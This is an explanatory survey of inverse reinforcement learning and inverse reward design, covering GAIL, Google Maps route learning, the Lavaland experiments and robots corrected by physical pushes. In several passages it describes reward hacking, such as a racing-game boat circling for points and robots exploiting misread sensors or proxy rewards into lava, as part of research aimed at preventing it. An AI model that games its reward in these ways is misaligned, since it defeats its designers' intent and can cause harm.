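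Guided cost learning therefore improves q during training. After each change to the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning move q towards paths with high reward, and an entropy bonus keeps those paths varied. The original version also mixed in an approximation of the demonstrator's paths. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) traces the method to relative entropy IRL, which also used importance sampling but did not assume that the demonstrator was optimal in any sense.

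Guided cost learning keeps the 2008 objective, and with a linear reward it would still aim to match feature counts, but how closely it matches them depends on its samples. Because its reward is a neural network, it loses the same guarantees as deep maximum-entropy IRL. As Gleave and Toyer explain, it also builds on the 2008 model, which is sound only when each action has one possible outcome, so it has the same problem with the locked gate.

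### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm already used its reward as a classifier to separate the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, makes the classifier explicit. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another learns to distinguish them from real data. GAIL's classifier takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator. The policy learns to choose actions that the classifier attributes to her.

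If a state-action pair makes up 3% of the demonstrator's steps and 1% of the policy's, the best classifier gives it a 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 75% probability of coming from the demonstrator. Training then pushes the policy to produce that pair more often. Ideally, training ends when the frequencies match for every pair and the classifier always gives a probability of 50%.

A perfect match of this kind is stronger than matching k averages, because it gives the learner the same value as the demonstrator under any reward that depends on states and actions, linear or not. If the hospital robot's state includes its location, the robot would now avoid the corridor where patients sleep, even if nobody had listed the corridor as a feature. It would also copy every habit and mistake that its state can represent.

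GAIL's drawback is that it does not recover a usable reward. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes GAIL's goal as recovering the policy that matches the expert's trajectories. A classifier that always outputs 50% provides a constant reward, which cannot guide the robot in a new environment. GAIL also has no equivalent of Abbeel and Ng's limit on the number of rounds, and adversarial training can be unstable.

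Adversarial IRL, from 2018, learns a reward by giving its classifier the form exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's policy. According to Gleave and Toyer, if training converges to the demonstrator's policy, f equals Q − V from the soft Bellman equations. When each action has a certain outcome, f is the true reward plus a shaping term with V as the potential. But f depends on the transitions of the training environment, so it can mislead a robot whose actions have different effects. Recovering a reward without this problem requires further assumptions.

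Good performance on standard tests is weak evidence that such methods have learned the right reward. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding about Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls. The robot learns to hop, apparently competently, even when its only reward is a constant positive amount for each step before the fall.

### Two hundred million states

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues applied IRL to the world's road network. Their model had about 200 million states, compared with 300,000 in the Pittsburgh taxi study, and they trained it on about 110 million routes. They learned a reward rather than a policy because a policy would have to cover every combination of position and destination, while a reward needs only one value per road segment. Google can compute these values in advance and pass them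 to an ordinary route planner.

Planning again after every change to the reward takes the most computation. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also made training 2.7 times as fast by simplifying the maps, for example by merging any point that has a single exit with the next one.

Their main algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), considers all possible continuations for the first H steps and then assumes that the driver takes the best remaining route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds with little computation. With H = 0, RHIP is essentially maximum margin planning. With H = 1, it is the junction-by-junction model of Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on H, it is maximum-entropy IRL. H = 10 worked best and also trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy version. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers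 may compare all routes over a short distance and approximate beyond it.

The table shows how often each method predicted a driver's exact route in nine test cities.

| Method | Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | Travel time | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with penalties | Tuned by hand | 42.7% |
| Maximum margin planning | Linear | 42.4% |
| Maximum entropy | Linear | 45.2% |
| RHIP | Linear | 45.5% |
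| RHIP | Neural network | 46.3% |
| RHIP | Neural network plus a correction for each road segment | 50.3% |

Maximum margin planning did no better than the penalties engineers had tuned by hand, but the methods that allow for random mistakes did better. Replacing the linear reward with a neural network added less than one percentage point. The largest gain came from the corrections, 360 million parameters that training keeps at zero unless the data support changing them. They account for 4.0 of the 7.6 percentage points the full model gained over the hand-tuned penalties.

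These corrections often compensate for errors in the map data. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the planner sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which offsets the incorrect marking and does not indicate that drivers prefer going through the gate.

Barnes and colleagues report that the worldwide share of exact matches for cars rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which they tested only in the nine cities, the gain was 24.1%. Overlap between predicted and actual car routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%.

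As with the taxis, all these figures measure agreement with what drivers did. The trips came from people using navigation, so some may reflect the app's earlier suggestions as well as the drivers' own preferences. Barnes and colleagues tried to remove poor routes from the data, but they accept that their model will still learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

### Several objectives, crowds and language models

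A single set of weights can also describe a mixed group badly, such as walkers, some of whom always keep to the paving while others always cross some grass. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) sort demonstrations into groups, fit separate maximum-entropy weights to each, and look for places off limits to everyone. The algorithm alternates between estimating which group each path belongs to and updating the weights and constraints.

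The algorithm rules out an unvisited place if this raises the probability of the observed paths enough. In the park, removing the two-cell route, which had a probability of 0.116, would raise the probability of every walk on the other two routes by 13%. On a 6 by 6 grid, Shah and colleagues used 20 paths, half from a simulated walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. The algorithm correctly ruled out the water, but it also ruled out ordinary cells that neither walker had happened to visit.

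In other settings, people's rewards depend on what everyone else does. A mean-field game models a large population in which each member responds to the overall distribution of the others. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends maximum causal entropy to such games when the reward is a long-run average. Without discounting, repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equations may not converge, so the paper modifies the transition probabilities to restore convergence.

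With linear features, finding the weights remains a convex problem, and gradient descent provably works. Convergence guarantees also cover a more flexible class of non-linear rewards. In simulations of spreading malware and consumer choice, the learned policies closely matched the experts'. The theory assumes that the population is already in equilibrium and that the learner knows the population's distribution and average features exactly.

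Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, used IRL to recover the reward used to train language models. They trained small models to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then compared each model's answers with those of its untrained version. They treated the trained model's answer as always better. In this one-step setting, maximum-entropy IRL reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

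Their "failure-aware" version puts extra emphasis on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It can raise the rationality coefficient for these pairs, as if the trained model's answers were more reliable there. When Patel and colleagues trained a fresh model with the recovered rewards, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

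The evidence that the method recovers the true reward more accurately is mixed. The version that finds its own failures classified toxic text best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.80 against 0.76 for standard maximum-entropy IRL. But the results table puts it at a distance of 0.82 from the true reward, worse than standard IRL's 0.71, although Patel and colleagues write that it came closest. Only the versions that used the true toxicity labels to find failures came closer than standard IRL.

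They also prove that the extra constraints leave fewer rewards to choose from, but the remaining rewards are better only if the constraints are correct. Sometimes the trained model's answer will be the more toxic of the two, so the pair's label will be wrong. A good reward would disagree with that label, and the algorithm would treat the disagreement as a failure and push the reward towards the mistake.

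## 2017: Inverse reward design

All the methods so far infer the reward from behaviour. Many engineers, however, never record a demonstration and instead write a reward and tune it by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) argued that a robot should treat the finished reward, too, as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for.

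In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to recognise both kinds of ground, then writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Later the robot goes somewhere with lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises this reward may drive into the lava. Researchers call such unforeseen harm a negative side effect. A related failure is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, such as a boat in a racing game that circles to collect points and never finishes the race.

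The method relies on Alice's reward having worked on the lawns and paths where she tested it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment earns more true reward. This assumption does not cover how the proxy performs in other environments. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's lawns as the one she wrote, so the robot has no reason to think it less likely to be what she meant.

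"Inverse Reward Design" compares this to the way people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The robot similarly considers which other rewards the designer could have written.

Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a reward is worth writing even if the robot will not take it literally, because it is often the easiest way for a person to indicate good behaviour. Nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by operating its motors directly, but a person can state a goal and let a planner find the movements.

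### The reward design problem and its inverse

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) had earlier studied the forward version of the problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They took an evolutionary view, in which a fitness function scores everything an agent does in its lifetime. The best reward function, which need not resemble the fitness function, is the one that leads an agent learning from it to the highest average fitness over a range of environments.

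Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated agent on a 6 by 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and positive rewards whenever it was not hungry. Every reward function that did better than the best one that ignored thirst penalised thirst. Anyone who took the best reward function literally would conclude that its designer cared about thirst, but the thirst penalty was there only to help a slow learner find food.

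Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* also starts from the observation that a designer can benefit from giving a limited agent goals different from her own. In inverse reward design (IRD), it is the designer who is limited, and her proxy differs from the true reward because she makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a reward design problem by four things:

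- the true reward;
- a world model, which is a Markov decision process without its reward;
- the set of proxies the designer can choose from;
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory when the robot has a given proxy.

The designer tries to pick the proxy that will lead the robot to earn the most true reward in that world. In the inverse problem, the robot has everything on this list except the true reward. It also has the proxy she picked and a prior over possible true rewards, and it must compute the posterior, the updated distribution over those rewards given her choice.

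The world model represents the training environment. In an AXRP podcast interview (Filan, 2021), Hadfield-Menell described two versions of it. In the first, a company might fill a warehouse with mock living rooms and have its engineers adjust the reward until a tidying robot behaves well in all of them. The company then has an exact record of the environments that shaped the reward. The second version is the designer's mental picture of where the robot will work, which is much harder to obtain.

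### A model of a fallible designer

The designer expects the robot to follow the maximum-entropy distribution of 2008, with probabilities proportional to exp(w̃·f(ξ)), where w̃ stands for the proxy's weights. Averaging the feature counts f(ξ) over this distribution gives φ̃, the feature expectations that the proxy produces in training. If the true weights are w*, the proxy earns w*·φ̃ on average, and the probability that she writes it is

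P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

This is the Boltzmann rule again, and β now measures how good she is at writing rewards.

Suppose that the training environment is the park with three equally long routes, which cross 0, 1 and 2 cells of grass, and that it contains no lava. The designer writes a proxy with a weight of −1 on grass and 0 on lava. Under this proxy, the maximum-entropy robot takes the three routes with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so φ̃ is 0.425 for grass and 0 for lava. If the true weights are g for grass and l for lava, the exponent is

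β(0.425g + 0·l) = 0.425βg.

The lava weight has disappeared. The same happens for every other proxy she could have written, because a robot cannot cross lava in an environment that has none, whatever its reward. The posterior on the lava weight therefore equals the prior, provided the prior treats the weights on lava and grass as independent.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety*, a report on the conference where the paper appeared, the robot considers lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent and lava-seeking rewards equally likely. Strictly, this holds only if they were equally likely in the prior, because training without lava leaves the odds between them unchanged.

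The robot would reach the same posterior whether the designer gave lava a reward of 0 or −10, because the training environment contains no lava. Even if she foresaw lava and added the penalty deliberately, it would have no effect. When Filan asked how a designer should respond to a robot that reasons this way, Hadfield-Menell suggested adding the missing terrain to the development environment. He also pointed out that designers choose their test environments partly to convey what matters, and that the model leaves this information out.

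### A normaliser inside a normaliser

The proportionality sign in the designer's rule hides a sum. Her probabilities must add up to 1 over all the proxies she could have written, so the posterior is

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(βw·φ̃) / Z̃(w), where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(βw·φ̃(v)) dv.

The integral runs over every possible proxy v, and φ̃(v) contains the feature expectations that v would produce in training. Without the division by Z̃(w), a reward that gave every route a high value would look like an excellent explanation of any proxy.

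Suppose the proxy's grass weight can only be −1, 0 or +1, and the true weight g is equally likely to be any of the three. With β = 5, a designer who dislikes grass (g = −1) writes the −1 proxy 94% of the time. One who doesn't care about grass (g = 0) writes it a third of the time, and one who likes grass (g = +1) writes it 0.3% of the time. After seeing the −1 proxy, the robot therefore assigns probabilities of 74%, 26% and 0.2% to true weights of −1, 0 and +1.

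As with the apples, the answer depends on what else the designer could have written. Suppose −5 was also an option. A noisy robot would have avoided grass far more reliably with that proxy, so a designer who minded grass would probably have chosen it. Her choice of −1 suggests that she doesn't care much. The probabilities change to 30% for g = −1, 69% for indifference and 0.8% for liking grass. A robot that gets the list of alternatives wrong can therefore misjudge the designer's preferences even if she made no mistake.

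With three or four proxies the sum is easy, but weights usually vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral. Finding φ̃(v) for each proxy in the integral requires solving a planning problem, and the integral is different for each candidate w. Sampling methods such as Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk compare candidates by the ratio of their probabilities, so the constant that makes the whole posterior add up to 1 cancels. Z̃(w) changes with w, so it does not cancel. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable because one intractable constant is inside another. The two constants are easy to confuse, and a reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, at first thought that the integral in Z̃(w) should run over true rewards.

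### Two approximations

The first approximation replaces the integral with a sum over N randomly chosen proxies, plus one extra term for the candidate itself:

Ẑ(w) = exp(βw·φ_w) + Σ exp(βw·φᵢ).

Here φ_w contains the feature counts of a robot that optimises w, and φᵢ those of a robot that optimises the i-th sampled proxy. (The formula in the 2017 paper omits the first exponential; Hadfield-Menell's dissertation has the correct version.) The extra term helps because a sum of exponentials is often close to its largest term, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour that optimises w. In the example with three proxies, the largest term makes up 94% of the sum for g = −1. A random sample that missed it would make Ẑ far too small, so the candidate would look far too likely.

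The robot needs to find the counts φᵢ only once, so each new candidate requires solving one more planning problem. This is computationally feasible wherever IRL is.

The second approximation avoids proxies altogether and borrows the normaliser from maximum-entropy IRL:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(βw·φ̃) / Z(w)^β, where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ξ)) over all trajectories.

Apart from the prior, this is the probability that maximum-entropy IRL would give to β demonstrations with average feature counts φ̃, because each demonstration contributes one factor of exp(w·f(ξ))/Z(w). The robot computes how it would behave under the proxy in training, then runs IRL as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times, where β is larger if the designer is assumed to be more reliable.

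With β = 5, this gives probabilities of 79%, 21% and 0.3% for the three grass weights, close to the exact 74%, 26% and 0.2%. But the borrowed normaliser does not depend on the alternatives, so adding −5 to the list leaves the result unchanged, although it completely changes the exact answer. Leaving the prior aside, the most likely reward under this approximation is always the proxy itself, because the proxy's weights generated the imaginary demonstrations. The value of β determines only how much doubt remains about whatever the training environment tested.

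### Shifting the features

Both versions of the posterior ignore shifts in the features. Suppose that someone redefines the features so that every trajectory's counts increase by the same list φ₀, for example by counting 10 extra cells of grass on every route. This adds w̃·φ₀ to the proxy reward of every trajectory, which leaves the robot's choice between them unchanged. Its feature expectations simply become φ̃ + φ₀, and the same holds for every other proxy. The designer's rule becomes

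exp(βw·(φ̃ + φ₀)) / ∫ exp(βw·(φ̃(v) + φ₀)) dv

= exp(βw·φ₀) exp(βw·φ̃) / ( exp(βw·φ₀) ∫ exp(βw·φ̃(v)) dv )

= exp(βw·φ̃) / Z̃(w),

which is the original expression. In the maximum-entropy version, every term of Z(w) gains a factor of exp(w·φ₀), so Z(w)^β gains exp(βw·φ₀) and cancels the same factor in the numerator. The argument needs the shift to be equal for all trajectories. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give every run the same number of steps, so adding a constant to the features of each state has this effect.

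This property is desirable because the designer's wishes do not depend on where the count of grass cells starts. However, it also means that the posterior contains no information about the absolute level of reward, which causes problems when the robot starts to plan.

### Planning for the worst case

The robot now enters a test environment with two routes to the target, one across a cell of lava and the other across a cell of grass. Under the proxy reward, the lava route scores 0 and the grass route scores −1, so a robot that treats the proxy as the true reward takes the lava route.

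Suppose the grass weight is known to be −1, and the lava weight is −5, 0 or 5 with equal probability. The mean lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward also takes the lava, and inferring a distribution has not changed its behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir had shown that maximising expected reward under a distribution over rewards is the same as planning with the mean reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each route by the least favourable reward it considers possible. The lava route's worst case is −5 and the grass route's is −1, so the robot crosses the grass. It would cross four cells of grass to avoid one cell of lava.

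Filan objected that maximising expected utility is normally the right approach. Hadfield-Menell replied that risk aversion compensates for a careless prior. Their Gaussian prior treats very good and very bad surprises as equally likely, whereas real failures can be catastrophic. If the lava weight were equally likely to be −50, 0 or 5, its mean would be −15, and a robot that maximised expected reward would avoid lava without being risk-averse. Filan noted that a prior with heavier tails would not help unless the extra probability was on bad outcomes. With worst-case planning, the designer does not have to specify how bad an unknown failure might be.

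However, she still has to specify how cautious the robot should be, indirectly, through the number of rewards it samples from the posterior. The robot takes the minimum over these samples, and a larger set tends to contain worse rewards. With a Gaussian prior, the lowest of 10 samples is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 1,000 about 3.2. Hadfield-Menell relates the method to Value-at-Risk, a financial risk measure based on a low percentile of the possible outcomes. With 19 samples, for example, the minimum falls on average at the 5th percentile.

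The robot can also take the minimum in two ways. It can choose one worst reward for the whole trajectory, or a different one at every step:

whole trajectory: maximise over ξ the minimum over i of wᵢ·f(ξ);

each step: maximise over ξ the sum over t of the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(sₜ).

Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of unfamiliar mud, and there are two sampled rewards. One gives lava −5 and mud +5, and the other reverses these values. The route scores 0 under either reward, so it looks harmless by the whole-trajectory rule, but it scores −10 by the stepwise rule. The stepwise rule is more pessimistic than any single reward could justify, but it is much less sensitive to gaps in the sample. To penalise the route, it needs one sample that is bad for lava and another that is bad for mud, whereas the whole-trajectory rule needs a single sample that is bad for both. The stepwise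 rule also keeps the problem an ordinary Markov decision process. The whole-trajectory rule does not, but the linear programming method of Syed and colleagues can solve the resulting problem.

Researchers still work on worst-case planning over a set of rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, defined by their correlation with the true reward.

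### A point of comparison

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that it took him a long time to find out why. Because of the invariance to shifts, each sampled reward includes an arbitrary constant that can't be determined from the training environment. These constants don't affect how routes compare under a single reward, but they matter a great deal when the robot looks for the minimum across several rewards.

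Suppose the sampling procedure happened to add 20 to every route under the first of the three possible lava weights, nothing under the second and −20 under the third.

| Sampled reward | Lava route | Grass route |
|---|---|---|
| Lava −5, constant +20 | 15 | 19 |
| Lava 0, constant 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Lava +5, constant −20 | −15 | −21 |
| Worst case | −15 | −21 |

With these constants, the one reward that strongly favours lava is the worst case for both routes, so the cautious robot drives into the lava.

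The remedy is to subtract a reference value cᵢ from each sampled reward, so that the samples have a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. The first fixes the value of the starting state at zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the sampled rewards differ widely. The second fixes the value of the feature counts from training, so an uncertain robot tries to reproduce the behaviour that the proxy reward led to in training. The third subtracts ln Z(wᵢ), the logarithm of the maximum-entropy normaliser, so each route is scored relative to the others available under the same reward.

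The choice of reference can decide the outcome. If the lava route were the reference, it would score 0 under every reward. The grass route would score 4, −1 or −6, and would lose because its worst case is −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that the reference option wins unless another option scores higher under every sampled reward.

Filan asked how predictable such a robot would be, and contrasted a text editor, which does exactly what he types, with a search engine, which guesses what he means. Hadfield-Menell said that a designer specifies the predictable part through the reference. "If you want to do something different when you don't know what to do," he said, someone has to specify what that is. The robot can use the posterior to identify what it is unsure about, but cannot get a safe alternative from it.

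### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with targets to reach. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. For each method, they measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

The first of four conditions tested for side effects. The robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, but lava never appeared in training. The worked example uses the same setup.

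The second condition tested reward hacking. Two sensors each classified cells as grass, dirt or target, and in training they always agreed. In the test maps, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for a target on the first sensor and ignores the second. A reward that used only the second sensor, or averaged the two, would have led to the same behaviour in training. A cell that only the first sensor reads as a target could therefore be worth 1, 0.5 or 0, before any penalty for grass, depending on which reward is true. A cell that both sensors read as a target is worth 1 under all three rewards, so the cautious robot goes there.

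The other two conditions were harder because the robot had no feature for lava or any other terrain. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's intended values were +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, the researchers used 1,000 examples of these three terrains to fit a reward that was a linear function of the 50 numbers. In the classifier condition, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and based the reward on its labels.

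Before the main experiment, they compared the six combinations of planning rule and reference. Taking the minimum at every step made the largest difference, and the counts from training were the best reference. They attribute the second result to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route much like those it already knew. In a very different environment, another reference might do better.

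In the main experiment, robots that used IRD avoided lava much more often than robots that took the proxy literally. The method reduced both side effects and reward hacking, although the robot wasn't told which to expect. Most impressively, it did about as well with raw observations as in the two simpler conditions, even though no single weight represented lava. Training constrains the reward only along the directions in which dirt, grass and targets vary. If lava differs from them in some other direction, the sampled rewards assign it different values, and the robot stays away because it plans for the worst of them.

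All the methods did much worse with classifier features. The classifier has no label for lava, so it gives lava cells one of its existing labels. If a map has five lava cells and each has a one-in-three chance of being labelled as a target, the chance of at least one false target is 87%, and the literal robot will head for it. IRD did worse for a different reason. The robot's imagined behaviour in training depends on terrain labels from the classifier, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. IRD has to find a linear reward that reproduces this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward is. Finding such a reward is much easier with raw observations, because the proxy is itself linear in the same numbers.

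The experiment measures only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The researchers also used the first two conditions to choose their planning method, then reported results for those same conditions. The proxy rewards were random in the first two conditions and set by the researchers in the other two. The experiment therefore shows what follows if designers behave as the model assumes, but not whether they do. One of the NIPS reviewers asked for a test on a real problem with a reward designed by a person.

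### Gold, colours and repeated mistakes

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses good things, such as a giant pot of gold, the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give. If gold never appeared in training, the posterior over its weight is as wide as the one for lava, and the worst case is just as bad. More computation would not help, because the training environment contains no information that distinguishes gold from lava. They expected that the robot would have to ask the designer, and later work, including *Active Inverse Reward Design*, pursued this idea.

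Computation is another obstacle. IRD must solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, which is slow in almost any setting larger than a small grid. In a comment on Armstrong's (2021) *Immobile AI makes a move*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that at least one attempt to scale up IRD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley "proved challenging to get working".

The method also needs a prior that includes the true reward, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it would fail in Lavaland if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour. In their pictures, targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so a linear reward without a constant term must give yellow the sum of what it gives red and green. If a target is worth 10 and grass −1, lava must be worth 11. Every reward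 that fits the training terrain would make lava the best thing on the map. The robot would drive into it, because the sampled rewards would show no variation that could signal uncertainty. Another of the NIPS reviewers asked where the prior should come from, and conceded that there would be no universal answer.

Finally, IRD assumes that the designer's proxy is good evidence about everything in the training environment. It protects against what she left out of that environment, but not against her mistakes about what is in it. Suppose she minds damage to grass (g = −1) but wrongly believes her robot is too light to cause any, so she writes a grass weight of 0. With the same three proxies as before and β = 5, the robot concludes that she is probably indifferent to grass and assigns a probability of only 12% to g = −1.

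Testing in more places does not necessarily help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines proxies from several environments, assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward. So if the designer holds the same false belief in three such parks, the probability the robot assigns to the truth falls to 0.4%.

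## From 2017: Robots corrected by hand

A person standing next to a robot may notice a mistake that inverse reward design did not prevent, and push the robot's arm to correct it. Robots that work near people commonly use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. The arm gives way when she pushes and returns to that path when she lets go. If it is carrying her mug too high above the table, she has to hold the arm down for the whole movement.

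Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that such a push is usually deliberate and is therefore evidence that the robot's reward is wrong. Their robot changes its reward weights in response, replans, and carries the mug lower for the rest of that run. Earlier work on corrections had mostly aimed to improve the next attempt.

### From a push to an intended path

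Papers in this line write θ for the reward weights and Φ(ξ) for the feature counts of a trajectory ξ. The reward at each moment is

θ·φ − λ‖u_H‖²,

where u_H is the torque (turning force) that the person applies to the robot's joints and λ is the price of her effort. She wants the task done her way, and she would rather not push at all. She knows θ and the robot does not, which makes this a partially observable Markov decision process, one in which part of the state is hidden. Each push is an observation of the hidden part. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the person as Boltzmann-rational, with the possible pushes as her options and the value of the resulting motion as their reward.

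An exact solution would give the robot the best response to every push, but nobody can compute one fast enough. The hidden-state problem for a seven-joint arm has 14 dimensions for positions and speeds, plus one for each feature. In the journal version of this work, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that recent solvers had not found exact solutions within a second even for a toy problem with four dimensions. The robot therefore takes four short cuts:

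1. It plans as if it will know the true weights a moment later. This separates learning from acting, but it also means that the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants.
2. It keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability distribution.
3. It plans one path from start to goal instead of a policy for every state, and follows that path under impedance control.
4. It treats each push as a sign of a whole path that the person would have preferred.

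The preferred path ξ_H comes from bending the planned path ξ_R:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H.

U_H equals the push at the present moment and zero at all other times, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the whole path curves smoothly in the direction of the push while its ends stay fixed.

The Boltzmann rule then applies to paths, with a penalty for moving far from the plan. Its normaliser would run over all possible paths, so Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it by expanding around the planned path (Laplace's method), which gives

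P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp( θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² ).

The prior over weights is a Gaussian with variance α, centred on the robot's starting weights. After the first push, the most probable new weights θ′ are those that maximise

θ′·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2α.

The effort penalty has dropped out because it does not contain the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

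θ′ = θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

Each later push adds another term of the same kind, because the model treats the pushes as independent of each other. If the corrected path stays further from the person than the planned path did, the weight on distance from the person rises. Maximum margin planning makes the same update, apart from its bonuses, when it treats the corrected path as a new demonstration.

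The approximate probability keeps growing as the weights move in the direction of the correction, so the data place no limit on how far the weights should move. In practice, α limits each step, and learning stops when the person is satisfied and stops pushing.

### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a JACO2, a robot arm with seven joints. Ten people from the Berkeley campus, all with technical backgrounds, worked with a learning robot and with one that used only impedance control. The robot carried a cup in three tasks. It tilted the cup in one, carried it too high above the table in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Everyone tried each task twice with each robot. The researchers chose the true reward, showed participants the faulty path and the desired one, and asked them to correct the robot with as little pushing as possible.

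In 15-second runs, learning significantly reduced the total force people applied and the time they spent pushing, and it brought the robot's paths closer to the desired ones (p < 0.0001 for all three). The ratings below use a seven-point scale where higher is always better, so a high score for effort means the robot needed little correction.

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
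| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Did not surprise me | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The last two differences are not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot would "seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

Impedance control is a weak baseline, because a robot that never learns will always need more pushing. Losey and colleagues added a stronger baseline in simulation, a robot that keeps the bent path after each push but does not change its reward. It needed more corrections to get round a laptop than the learning robot, which followed the desired path by itself after four. They also compared the learning robot with one that kept a full probability distribution over two candidate weights. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes,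 the normalised regret (the reward lost compared with the ideal path) was 0.62 for the learning robot's faster method and 0.55 for the full distribution, so the faster method's short cuts raised regret fairly little in this small problem.

### One feature at a time

In each task of the first study, only one weight needed correcting. When more weights are unknown, a single push can also change weights that the person did not mean to correct.

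Suppose a robot gives distance from the person a weight of 0 and path length a weight of −1. She pushes the arm away from her body. The corrected path scores 0.4 more on distance, but it is also 0.2 longer. With α = 0.5, the new weights are

distance: 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

length: −1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.9.

She wanted the first change. The second makes the robot a little more willing to take detours, everywhere and for any reason, although she accepted a longer path only because she could not avoid one. If she had to make the same push three times before the robot preferred her path, the length weight would end up at −0.7.

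*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, by Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018), proposed that the robot update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example, this gives (0.2, −1). The method assumes that the person means to change one weight and corrects perfectly. Her push would then change the feature counts exactly as they would change if the robot replanned its best path with that weight raised or lowered. Computing these changes for every weight takes too long during a push, so the method also assumes that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The best match is then the feature with the largest change, provided that all the features are on comparable scales.

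Losey and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated person who wanted a cup carried lower but also tended to pull it towards her body. She had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. With a simulated person who made no errors, the two versions behaved identically.

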